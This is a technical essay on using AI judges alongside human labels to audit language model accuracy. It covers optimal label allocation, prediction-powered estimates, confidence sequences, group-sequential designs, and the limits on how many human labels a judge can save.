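| $5 | $0.01 | 405 | 7,850 | $2,100 | $3,415 |
| $10 | $0.05 | 413 | 5,070 | $4,390 | $6,830 |
| $50 | $0.02 | 396 | 17,200 | $20,150 | $34,150 |
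| $0.20 | $0.02 | 496 | 1,360 | $126 | $137 |
| $5 | $1.00 | 541 | 1,050 | $3,750 | $3,415 |

In the first four rows, the number of gold labels barely changes because it is already close to the floor of 390 set by ρ². Lowering the price of an already cheap judge saves almost nothing, so an auditor should spend on a better judge instead. Prices matter in the last two rows. The crowd workers are so cheap that the judge saves only 7%, and the $1 judge costs more than it saves. A judge at that price could still be worthwhile if its verdicts were good enough to raise ρ² above 0.56.

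In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models check one another's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They calculated the cost of each judgment from the tokens the judge used and the standard API prices on October 10, 2026. They then asked how much a human label would have to cost before using a judge became worthwhile.

Only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and answering model had a break-even price. For the other 50, no price of human labels would have justified using the judge. The lowest break-even price was about $0.09, for GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and the others were $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. No pair had a break-even price on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

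Much of this pessimism comes from the choice of estimate. Choi and colleagues use human labels only to measure how often the judge passes right answers and wrong answers. They then work backwards from the judge's pass rate q to the true share:

estimate = (q − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The tuned estimate also uses the direct evidence about the pass rate in the human labels. For the auditor's stricter judge, it needs 390 gold labels, compared with 683 with no judge. The method of Choi and colleagues would need about 892, even with unlimited judge calls and an ideal split of those labels between right and wrong answers.

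If humans label a random sample of answers, the backward calculation needs (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times as many human labels as using human labels alone, so it saves labels only when ρ² is above one half. The tuned estimate needs 1 − ρ² times as many, so any judge with some correlation saves labels if its calls are cheap enough. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5's answers, yet the backward calculation needed four times as many labels as using human labels alone. That implies ρ² was at most 0.20. With the tuned estimate, such a judge might still have saved up to a fifth of the labels.

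The price of a gold label also includes more than one reviewer's fee. Choi and colleagues advise adding the cost of repeated annotation, expert adjudication and settling disagreements when a study needs them to reach a trusted verdict. A high price per gold label is realistic in such audits, and the higher the price, the more money the judge saves.

### A rule based on the judge's raw error

Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a labelled share from a different measure of the judge's quality. They use E, the average squared difference between the gold label and the judge label. For pass/fail verdicts this is simply the share of answers on which the two disagree. Their Proposition 1 gives the best fixed share as

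π = √(r × E / (σ² − E)) if E < σ²/(1 + r),

and 1 otherwise, which means that humans label every item. The structure matches the rule for the tuned estimate, with E in place of σ²(1 − ρ²), the variance that remains after tuning.

The auditor's judge disagrees with humans on 12% of answers, so E is 0.12 and σ² is 0.16. The formula gives a gold-label share of about 11%. Without tuning, the audit needs about 531 gold labels on 4,850 judged answers and costs about $2,750, which is $660 less than human labels alone but $580 more than the tuned plan.

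The lenient judge has the same E, so Proposition 1 assigns it the same share and cost. With the tuned estimate, the bill is about $2,400 with the lenient judge and $2,170 with the stricter one. The rule also rejects the weak judge that disagreed with humans on 22% of answers, because 0.22 exceeds the variance of the gold labels. Tuning would let the auditor use that judge and save about 7%.

A constant bias in the judge's labels also makes the estimate more variable here. In this design, a human labels each answer independently with probability π, and the estimate multiplies every observed difference between the human and judge labels by 1/π. Because the number of labelled answers varies by chance, the correction for a constant bias comes out slightly too large or too small each time. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a weight λ once all the labels are in, but they apply it to the judge's raw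 labels without first subtracting the average label. For the auditor's judge, this lowers the variance by less than 2%.

Almost all of the loss comes from the estimate, since the share is close to right. If the auditor labelled 11% of the judged answers, as Proposition 1 recommends, but drew a plain random sample and used the tuned estimate, the audit would cost about $2,185, which is $18 above the minimum.

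When judge calls are expensive, the cut-off in Proposition 1 is too high, because it compares the mix with a plan in which humans label everything but the auditor still pays for the judge. Dropping the judge is cheaper than that plan. If a call costs a quarter as much as a gold label, an auditor following the proposition keeps any judge whose E is below 80% of σ², although the mix beats human labels alone only when E is below 36%. The discrepancy is harmless at the audit's prices, where the two cut-offs are 99.6% and 98.4%.

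The glide tutorial applies the same rule to simulated conversations, 10% of which contain a hallucination. It starts with 150 conversations labelled by both the human and the judge, then calculates a human-labelled share of 9.3%. By chance, 14.7% of the first batch contained hallucinations, but the true values would have given nearly the same share, 8.9%. The 575 human labels and 4,819 judge labels cost $5,991 and gave an interval that extended about 2.0 points to either side of the estimate. Spending the same money on 600 human labels alone would have given about 2.4 points.

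### Experiments with a cheap and an expensive rater

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on real data, most successfully on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of comparisons between two models' answers. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 across 1,073 comparisons. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the expensive rater instead of humans. It compared each pair ten times, five times in each order, and the majority verdict counted. The cheap rater was the much smaller Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on other pairs of models to predict Gemini's verdicts.

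They took the quantities the rule needs from comparisons between other models. To reach a root-mean-square error of 0.05, their best policy, which varied the labelled share from item to item, needed only about 40% of the budget of a baseline that used Gemini for every comparison. It needed about 50% on a subset that combined the quarter of items with the lowest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the highest. A fixed share also clearly beat the baseline.

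A 60% saving is too much to expect from the audit, and the set-up partly explains why it was so large. It is probably easier to predict a larger model's verdict, after training on thousands of its verdicts, than to predict a person's. The planners also started with good estimates from closely related comparisons, which a team evaluating a new kind of task won't have.

For such teams, the researchers tried a second procedure. The expensive rater first labels all of the first 200 items, and those labels are used to estimate the quantities the rule needs. The mixed plan then begins. Both the mixed plan and the baseline include the 200 labels in their final estimates. The mixed plans still had lower error than the baseline, but by a smaller margin than before.

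A win rate has a variance of at most 0.25, so the baseline needs no more than 100 labels to reach an error of 0.05. After 200 labels the error is already below 0.036, and the AI judge can help only if the study needs more precision than that. An initial batch of 200 fits easily into the audit's 411 labels, but in a study that needs only 200 human labels in total, it would leave no labels for the judge to save.

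The test on attributed question answering used human labels. In this task, a system must give a correct answer and cite a document that supports it. People had marked whether each answer met both conditions, and a language model with 11 billion parameters supplied the cheap score. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran this test only with the 200-label start. Both the fixed and the varying share did consistently better than using human labels alone, but varying the share added little. On Seahorse, a collection of human ratings of summaries, the cheap rater was so weak that the gain was small even when the policy used quantities calculated from the full dataset.

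These results support the fixed share as a sensible default, but they don't show how many human labels it typically saves, because the 40% figure comes from two AI raters under favourable conditions.

### Surveys that mix people and simulated respondents

Social scientists face the same choice when a language model can predict how people would answer a survey. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) choose the mix of predictions and human answers using what they call the PPI correlation, a measure of how far predictions can replace people's answers.

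*This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas made the combined data worth at most 11,275 human decisions. That corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.12. Predictions of this quality save money only if each costs less than about a thirtieth of a human answer. They meet that condition at $5 per human answer and $0.01 per prediction, but the best mix would cost less than 10% below using human answers alone.

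The software example by van Loon and Kanopka is more optimistic because it uses invented data in which predictions correlate with human answers at roughly 0.64 and 0.77. It estimates the effect of a persuasive message on a budget of $5,000. Surveying 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.0595. The program still recommends spending 97% of the budget on people, surveying 970 of them and simulating 7,500 more, which lowers the standard error to 0.0431.

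A survey with many questions raises a further problem, because the model may predict some answers well and others hardly at all. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, divide a fixed budget for human answers among the questions. They define a question's rectification difficulty A as the variance that remains after the tuned estimate has made the best use of the model. When predictions are plentiful and the estimate is an average, A is σ²(1 − ρ²). The best number of human answers to a question is proportional to

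√(wA/c),

where w is the question's importance and c is the price of a human answer to it.

The same rule works for an audit that reports several scores. Suppose the auditor wants separate pass rates for general and medical answers. Humans pass 80% of both, but the judge's ρ² is 0.43 for general answers and only 0.10 for medical ones. If both kinds of label cost the same and both scores matter equally, the auditor should buy about 126 medical labels for every 100 general ones. If doctors charge four times as much per label, the number of medical labels falls by half, to about 63 for every 100 general ones.

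Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the rule on 68 questions from a study of digital twins, where GPT-4o predicted particular people's answers, and on 133 questions from a large American election survey, where Gemini 2.5 Flash made the predictions. Compared with a baseline that spread the human answers evenly and did not use the model's predictions, their method lowered the mean squared error by 11.4% on the first dataset and 10.5% on the second, equivalent to saving about a tenth of the human answers. Tuned estimates with an even spread lowered the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%, so most of the gain came from moving human answers to the harder questions.

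Part of that gain doesn't depend on AI. The square-root rule goes back to Neyman's 1934 work, which assigned more observations to the parts of a survey where answers vary more. For 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, the best weight on the model's predictions was zero, so A is just the variance of the human answers.

The planner has to know A before anyone has answered the new survey. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict it from the wording of the questions and response options, using a model trained on earlier surveys that have both human answers and predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.73 for the digital twins and 0.48 for the election survey. Perfect knowledge of A would have reduced the error by 14.5% for the digital twins and 17.1% for the election survey, and the predictions achieved 79% and 61% of those reductions. If a prediction is wrong,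 the planner collects human answers to the wrong questions, which makes the estimates less precise, but the final intervals remain valid in large samples.

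## Labelling until the interval is narrow enough

The sample-size formula and the price rule both need ρ² before labelling starts, and a wrong forecast leaves the auditor with too many gold labels or too few. The auditor can avoid the forecast by sending answers to humans in small batches, recalculating the interval after each batch, and stopping once it is narrow enough. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) give a second reason to work this way in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. Many evaluations test whether a score clears a threshold, and the number of labels needed then depends on how far the true score is from that threshold, which nobody knows beforehand. An auditor with a fixed budget can run out of labels before the evidence is conclusive, or buy hundreds more than were needed.

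### Repeated looks at an ordinary interval

If the sample size is chosen in advance, an ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. An auditor who recalculates the interval as labels arrive creates more chances for a miss. If the calculations are equally spaced, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 8% for two calculations, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. If labelling never ended, the running average would eventually be more than 1.96 standard errors from the true value.

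Suppose the contract requires the assistant to be right on more than 77% of questions, and it is right on exactly 77%. If the auditor calculates the interval once, at the planned number of labels, it lies wholly above 77% in 2.5% of audits, and the auditor wrongly reports compliance. If the auditor instead recalculates it after every hundred labels, up to 1,000, and reports compliance the first time it lies wholly above 77%, the error rate rises to about 10%.

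The harm depends on the stopping rule. In 1965 Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved that if sampling stops when the ordinary interval reaches a target width, the interval's coverage approaches 95% as the target gets tighter. Under this rule, the stopping point depends on the estimated variance and very little on whether the estimate is high or low. With pass/fail labels the two are linked, because a high pass rate implies a small variance. An auditor who used only human labels and stopped at a half-width of 3 points would therefore stop a little early when the running pass rate was high, but this would raise the estimate by only about 0.1 points on average. The rule needs a minimum of about a hundred labels, because an unbroken run of passes at the start gives an estimated variance of zero.

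So an auditor who only wants a 3-point margin can keep checking the width of an ordinary interval and stop when it is narrow enough, with almost no loss of coverage. The coverage guarantee fails when the estimate itself influences the decision to stop, which often happens in practice. For example, labels may arrive over weeks, and a manager who sees a disappointing score may ask for another batch.

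### Betting against every candidate value

A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each label, and with 95% probability every interval in the sequence contains the true value. This guarantee holds whatever rule is used to decide when to stop labelling. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues trace the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967 (*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, 2018). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build such sequences from imaginary bets (*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, 2020).

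For every candidate value m of the true share, a bettor starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. Before each label arrives, the bettor chooses a stake λ. The label Y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(Y − m).

If m is the true share, this factor averages 1, so no choice of stakes makes money on average, but a sensible bettor's wealth grows if m is wrong.

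For a candidate share of 70% and λ = 0.476, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.143 and each fail multiplies it by 0.667. These factors would average 1 if the assistant were right on 70% of questions. If it is actually right on 80%, the wealth grows by about 2.6% per label.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in the 1930s, shows how much wealth is enough. In a fair game where wealth starts at $1 and never falls below zero, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If more than 5% of bettors reached $20 and then stopped betting, average wealth would exceed the $1 they each started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The bound covers the whole game, so it holds however often the auditor looks.

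At any moment, the 95% interval consists of the candidate values against which the bettor has not yet reached $20. The true share drops out only if the bettor reaches $20 in a fair game, which has a probability of at most 5%. To exclude values on both sides of the truth, the bettor can put half the money on passes and half on fails. The winning half must then grow about 40-fold, which takes about 143 labels for the candidate 70%. This figure assumes a bettor who sets the stake λ already knowing that the true share is 80%. Real methods adjust λ to the labels seen so far and need somewhat more labels.

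Adjusting the stakes also makes the intervals tight, because the bettor learns from the labels that the variance is smaller than the worst case and raises the stakes accordingly. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that labels lie between 0 and 1, would require about 2,050 human labels for a 3-point margin even with a single look, compared with 683 for the ordinary interval.

### Putting judge labels into the bets

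The judge can enter the game through the quantity on which the bettor bets. Suppose the judge scores every answer and a human checks each one with probability π. An unchecked answer contributes its judge label. A checked answer contributes

judge label + (gold label − judge label) / π.

Dividing by π weights each checked answer to represent the unchecked ones too, so the contributions average to the true share however biased the judge is. The labelled share that suits the audit's prices is 7.3%, which makes 1/π equal to 13.7. An answer then contributes −12.7 if a human finds that the judge wrongly passed it, and 13.7 if the human finds that the judge wrongly failed it.

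*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) applies this correction to e-values, a wider family of measures of evidence that includes the bettor's wealth. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. The paper's method corrects each factor that multiplies the wealth. It also lets the auditor improve the judge with the same labels that correct its score, which is not allowed under a fixed-size plan. This is safe because each correction compares a gold label with a prediction made before that label was known.

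Large corrections limit the stakes, because Ville's inequality requires that the bettor's wealth never fall below zero, even after the worst possible contribution. When a human labels every answer, the largest safe stake against 70% is 1/0.7, or 1.43. With a labelled share of 7.3%, it drops to 0.075, because a single wrongful pass would push wealth below zero at any higher stake. Csillag and colleagues express the limit as a minimum labelling probability of 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest factors by which one label could multiply the wealth. If the bettor risks everything, a is 0 and humans must check every answer.

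With small stakes, each answer adds little evidence, so the interval from a given log of answers stays wide when humans check only a small share of them. In the audit, the bettor can exclude 70% after about 1,390 judged answers, of which humans check 102. If humans check only 1% of answers, excluding 70% takes about 10,000 judged answers, though humans still check only about 100 of them.

With a very accurate judge, though, the bettor would stake far more if the limit allowed it. If humans check n answers and find no errors, the judge's error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So even with a perfect judge, it takes at least 100 checks to exclude a value 3 percentage points from the truth.

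Some methods widen the interval much more. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares configurations of a service using judge scores and occasional human audits. Its intervals are calculated as if each correction could always take either extreme value, a range of 2/π. Ao, Chen and colleagues call this choice conservative, and it is valid for every auditing policy they allow. For the auditor's judge, it would overstate the variance of the corrections by a factor of about 114 and make the part of the interval that comes from them nearly 11 times too wide.

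Uneven labelling creates the same difficulty in a milder form, because the answer least likely to be checked limits the stakes on all the others. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the judge is 99% sure that only a new model version answers a question correctly. A rule that minimises variance seldom sends such a question to a human. But the judge could be wrong, so the bettor has to keep every stake small enough not to go broke if it is. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that choosing questions at random beat their more elaborate rules on some synthetic datasets.

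### Sequences that are valid in large samples

The limit on stakes disappears if the auditor accepts a guarantee that holds only in large samples, as the ordinary interval's does. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, developed sequences of this kind. Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted them to the corrected and tuned estimates. The half-width is the usual standard error multiplied by

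√((1 + 1/x) × ln((1 + x)/α²)),

where α is the error rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval, and x is the number of gold labels times a constant that the auditor chooses beforehand. Statisticians call this a normal mixture, because it averages over bets of many sizes with normally distributed weights. The guarantee is reliable only if the auditor starts looking after enough labels have come in.

The Bayes-assisted version adds a prior belief that the judge is nearly unbiased. If the average difference between human and judge labels is close to zero, the interval around that difference gets narrower. If the difference is large, the interval gets wider, but it remains valid in large samples.

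The gain is small for a judge like the auditor's, which passes 76% of answers when humans pass 80%. With a prior tuned for 400 gold labels, the multiplier on the standard error of the difference falls from 3.04 to 2.97. It would fall to 2.87 if the judge had no bias and rise to about 3.27 if the bias were 8 points. The auditor must also reserve part of the 5% error allowance for the judge's average, which reduces the gain.

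### AAELI

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine exact betting with several judges and a changing labelling probability. Their method, AAELI, works through a stream of items:

1. Until 30 gold labels are in, humans check each item with the same probability, 20% in most of the experiments.
2. From then on, a statistical model trained on the gold labels so far predicts the human label of each new item from the judges' scores, and sets the probability that a human checks it.
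3. The method combines the gold label, if there is one, with the prediction. It learns from past items how much weight the prediction deserves, much as the tuned estimate does.
4. It updates a bettor's wealth for every candidate average and drops the candidates against which wealth has reached 20.
5. Labelling stops once the remaining candidates span no more than the target width.

The main real-data test used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks the answer the human voter preferred, which is about 62% of the time. The judges were three cheap models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. The test compared AAELI with four other methods that also used betting sequences. One checked items purely at random, and the other three varied the checking probability in different ways.

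AAELI needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to a total width of 0.10, or 5 points on either side. The next-best method, RASI, which mixes uncertainty-based and random checking, needed about 1,100. For a width of 0.07, AAELI needed about 1,970 labels, and no other method reached that width within the budget of roughly 2,000.

Part of the advantage comes from choosing which items humans check, but the betting and the learned weights matter more. In a simulation where every method checked items at random, AAELI needed 1,186 labels to reach an interval width of 0.07, 30% fewer than the method of Kilian and colleagues with the tuned estimate. AAELI's intervals also kept their 95% guarantee in other simulations where the judges were biased, made the same mistakes, or all failed on the same 8% of items. The guarantee depends on the random checking, and the quality of the judges affects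 only the width.

All of AAELI's rivals were sequential too, so these figures don't show what the freedom to stop costs.

### The price of free stopping

The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues keep their guarantee however often the auditor checks the results, but they are wider than ordinary intervals. The normal-mixture multiplier is smallest when x is about 8.2, where it is 3.035, compared with 1.96 for a fixed interval. The number of labels grows with the square of the multiplier, so the sequence needs (3.035/1.96)², or about 2.4 times as many labels for the same margin. The auditor has to choose the constant so that x reaches 8.2 near the expected stopping point. A rough guess will do, because the multiplier rises only to 3.25 at a quarter of the expected number of labels and to 3.13 at four times that number.

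AAELI's own results give nearly the same ratio. In the main simulation, with 10,000 items and about 2,000 human labels, the average confidence sequence ended with an interval from 0.472 to 0.526, a width of 0.054. When Gao, Hu and colleagues calculated a single fixed-sample interval at the end, its average width was 0.034. The squared ratio of the two widths is 2.5.

The table compares AAELI's label counts for an interval 0.10 wide in total with the counts needed using human labels alone. The last two columns are calculated from each dataset's average, using multipliers of 3.035 and 1.96. For AllSides, those columns give upper limits because its labels take three values.

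| Data | Average | AAELI | Best rival | Humans only, running interval | Humans only, fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.50 | 620 | 734 | 921 | 384 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 870 | 1,100 | 868 | 362 |
| AllSides (political leaning of articles) | 0.52 | 483 | 566 | 920 | 384 |
| Misinfo (misinformation in headlines) | 0.55 | 616 | 742 | 912 | 380 |

In every row, a fixed-size human sample with no judge would have needed fewer human labels than AAELI, including 362 instead of 870 on Chatbot Arena. AAELI improves on a human-only running interval by about a third in the simulation and on Misinfo, and probably by more on AllSides, but performs about the same on Chatbot Arena. The comparison is slightly unfair to AAELI because its guarantee is exact, while the normal mixture's holds only in large samples, but that can't account for a gap of 500 labels.

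In the audit, free stopping also adds more to the bill than the judge saves. With human labels alone, it raises the number of labels needed for a 3-point margin from 683 to about 1,640. With the stricter judge at the best mix of labels, it raises the gold labels from 411 to about 985 and the bill from $2,170 to about $5,200, compared with $3,415 for a fixed 683 human labels and no judge. Even if judge calls cost nothing, the judge would need a ρ² above 0.58 to offset the labels that free stopping adds.

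Free stopping is therefore an inefficient way to guard against an uncertain ρ². If the auditor fears that ρ² is 0.36 rather than 0.43, planning for the lower figure requires 46 extra gold labels, while a confidence sequence requires more than 570.

### When stopping early wins

The comparison changes when the auditor needs a decision and not a margin. Suppose the question is only whether the assistant is right on more than 70% of questions. If the true share is 80%, the interval can be as wide as 10 points on either side and still exclude 70%. With the stricter judge and plentiful judge calls, a typical audit reaches that point after

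3.035² × 0.16 × 0.57 / 0.1² ≈ 84

gold labels. That is about a fifth of the 411 labels in the fixed plan for a 3-point margin. A sequence tuned for some 985 labels, in case the auditor goes on to want the 3-point margin, would settle the 70% question after about 121.

A fixed test planned for exactly this 10-point gap would need only 72 labels for 80% power, and free stopping does not improve on that. It uses fewer labels than a fixed test when the planner allows for a much smaller gap. For example, someone who planned to detect a 5-point gap would buy about 286 labels, most of them unnecessary here.

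Free stopping requires many more labels when the assistant's true accuracy is close to the threshold. If the assistant were right on 71% of questions, a confidence sequence would need about 10,000 gold labels to exclude 70%. The auditor should therefore set a maximum number of labels before starting and accept that the audit may end without a decision.

Zhou and colleagues built SOLD for decisions of this kind. It compares an updated model with the old version and classifies the change as an improvement, a worsening or negligible, meaning that accuracy changed by less than a stated tolerance. The chance of error is at most 5%, whenever labelling stops. The method runs four betting games side by side, one for each direction at each edge of the tolerance. It uses the judge both to correct the estimate and to choose which questions humans label. If the two versions give identical final answers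 to a question, no human needs to review it.

The simulations used 3,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, and changes in accuracy of 0, 7, 9 or 11 points. When the two versions gave the same final answer to 85% of the questions, SOLD needed between 23 and 159 labels on average, depending on the size of the change and the judge's accuracy. When every question needed checking, the average was between 128 and 1,535 labels. When the true change was exactly 5 points, most runs labelled every question on which the versions differed before reaching a decision.

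Real data followed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 combinations of question set, update and tolerance on EVOUNA, a collection of answers marked by human annotators. In the four where the update improved accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.4 points more than the tolerance, labelling every question on which the two versions' answers differed took, on average, only 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD. On MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, sequential testing without a judge needed on average 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD. Using the judge but choosing questions purely at random reduced this to 1.36 times as many. Most of the saving therefore came from the judge, which favoured the correct version about 98% of the time when only one version was right. SOLD and the methods it was compared with made no wrong decisions in 28,800 runs on the two datasets.

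*CELEUS* (2026) addresses the more common task of estimating one model's score from a fixed pool of test questions. After each evaluation, it adds up the known results, uses a cheap model's predictions for the remaining questions, and corrects the total using the newly evaluated question. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated questions than earlier methods. A modest part of this reduction came from the cheap models, which had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding their predictions to a version of CELEUS without them reduced the number of evaluated questions by 10–23%.

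If an auditor cares about future questions as well as those in the pool, CELEUS uses Hoeffding's inequality to widen the interval, allowing for the pool being unrepresentative. With 10,000 logged answers and half of the 5% error allowance reserved for this step, this adds about 1.5 points on either side. That is half of the auditor's 3-point margin, and further labelling can't reduce it.

### A few planned looks

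Medical trials have long used a compromise called a group-sequential design. Researchers fix a maximum sample size and a small number of interim looks at the data, and use a multiplier larger than 1.96 to keep the error rate across all the looks at 5%. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues note that Jennison and Turnbull developed the matching intervals, called repeated confidence intervals, in the 1980s.

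The two standard designs spread the error differently across looks. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same multiplier at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design makes early stopping very hard and leaves the final analysis almost unchanged. Its multipliers for five looks are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

The next table applies both designs to the audit with the stricter judge. It assumes that the number of judged answers grows in proportion to the number of gold labels. The fourth column refers to the contract question when the true share is 80%.

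| Plan | Final multiplier | Gold labels for a 3-point margin | Most gold labels for 80% power on the contract question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, fixed number | 1.96 | 411 | 886 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 2.04 | 445 | 911 |
| Pocock, five looks | 2.41 | 623 | 1,089 |
| Confidence sequence, unlimited looks | 3.04 | 985 | about 1,700 |

The standard inflation factors for 80% power are 1.03 for O'Brien–Fleming and 1.23 for Pocock. They are smaller than the factors for a margin, 1.08 and 1.52, because early looks give extra chances to detect the effect. Audits under both designs also often stop before the maximum. On the contract question, at least 60% of O'Brien–Fleming audits would stop by the fourth look, at 729 labels, and about half of Pocock audits would stop by the third, at 653.

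The O'Brien–Fleming design is the better choice for most audits. It adds 34 gold labels to the plan for a 3-point margin. An auditor who only needs to know whether the assistant exceeds 70% would typically have the answer at the second look, after 178 labels. With Pocock's design, the auditor would typically have it at the first look, after 125 labels, but an audit that ran to the end would need 212 more labels than the original plan. Neither design protects an auditor who adds unplanned looks or keeps labelling past the maximum.

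*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) removes the first of these restrictions. The researcher plans an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. At any point before the end, a simulation fills in the missing observations as if there were no effect and estimates how likely the planned test is to reject the hypothesis of no effect. If there is no effect, the expected future value of this probability always equals its current value, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever gets close to 1. For example, if the final test has an error rate of 4.75% and the researcher stops early only when the predicted probability reaches 95%, the overall error rate is at most 0.0475/0.95, or 5%. Making up for the stricter final test takes about 1.5% more observations at 80% power, or 13 to 14 more gold labels on the contract question. Early stops are rarer than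 with a confidence sequence, because the evidence must be strong enough that the planned test would very likely reject even if the remaining labels showed no effect.

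## The case that judges rarely save more than half of the human labels

Every plan so far takes ρ² as given. Sceptics expect ρ² to be low for most judges, and if they are right, no plan saves many human labels.

Early measurements support this case. Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers, and found that the automatic metrics of 2018 saved 7–13% of the human labels. For one question-answering system, ROUGE scores correlated with human verdicts at only 0.31, a ρ² of about 0.10. ROUGE's main error was scoring correct answers too low. Of the distinct answers in the collection, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5, often because their wording differed from the reference answer's, while only 1.3% were wrong but scored above 0.5. Inconsistent raters reduced the saving further. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that the same metrics with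 perfectly consistent raters would have cut the labels needed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, and that a perfect metric with the existing raters would have cut them by a factor of 2.4 to 7.3.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that there is a ceiling on how many human labels a judge can save when it evaluates new models, which may be better than any available judge. Cheap evaluation would be most useful for these models. A strong judge might be expected to do far better than ROUGE, because a language model doesn't depend on matching words, but their argument applies to it too.

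### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' argument concerns pass/fail labels and starts from the limit described earlier, that no unbiased method can reduce the number of gold labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). They prove this with the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard statistical result that uses the information in the labels to give a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. If the analyst has no model of which questions are hard, this bound equals the variance of the tuned estimate at its best weight.

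Humans pass a share p of the answers, and the judge agrees with humans on a share a. If a is at least one half but no higher than p, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

The condition is meant to describe evaluation at the frontier. Consider a test with two possible answers, where the judge works out its own answer and passes any answer that matches. Here a is the judge's accuracy and p is the evaluated model's accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

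To see why the limit holds, we can sort the answers into two piles, those the judge passed and those it failed. The judge's verdicts account for the difference between the piles, but not for the variance of the gold labels within them, which averages σ²(1 − ρ²). If the less common gold label in a pile has share m, the variance within that pile is m(1 − m), which is at least m/2 because m is at most one half. The leftover variance is therefore at least half the average of m over all answers.

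That average is also an error rate. It belongs to someone who sees only the judge's verdict and guesses the gold label as well as possible. Such a guesser has four options: repeat the verdict, reverse it, always say pass, or always say fail. Their error rates are 1 − a, a, 1 − p and p. When a lies between one half and p, the smallest of these is 1 − p, so the best guesser ignores the judge and always says pass. The leftover variance is then at least (1 − p)/2, out of a total of p(1 − p), which gives

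ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2p).

This is at most one half, because p can't exceed 1, and the ceiling is usually lower. For a model that is right on 80% of questions, a judge that meets the condition saves at most 37.5% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove the pass/fail case by a longer optimisation. The shorter proof here adapts the one they give for judges that report probabilities.

A good judge can fall under the limit without getting any worse, as the auditor's stricter judge shows. In the table, its sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.80 while the assistant improves.

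| | Assistant right on 80% | Assistant right on 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge fails, per 1,000 | 240 | 156 |
| Of these, answers that humans also fail | 160 | 64 |
| Agreement | 88% | 89% |
| ρ² | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Gold labels for a 3-point margin, no judge | 683 | 314 |
| Gold labels with unlimited judge calls | 390 | 228 |

With the weaker assistant, two thirds of the answers the judge fails are wrong. With the better one, only 41% are, so an answer the judge fails is more likely right than wrong. The assistant's accuracy overtakes the judge's agreement rate at about 89%.

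An auditor who reused the old ρ² for the new version would plan for about 179 gold labels when the audit needs 228. A 3-point margin is also coarse when only 8% of answers are wrong. Shrinking the margin in proportion to the failure rate, to 1.2 points, would take about 1,960 gold labels without the judge and 1,430 with it.

The saving can be far smaller still if the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that the model answers correctly every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge then passes all of the model's wrong answers, because it gives the same ones, and fails only correct answers. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 1/9 in this case. If the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 92%, ρ² is about 0.01. The judge would also rank a set of such models in exactly the wrong order, because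 a better model disagrees with the judge more often.

### High agreement guarantees no saving

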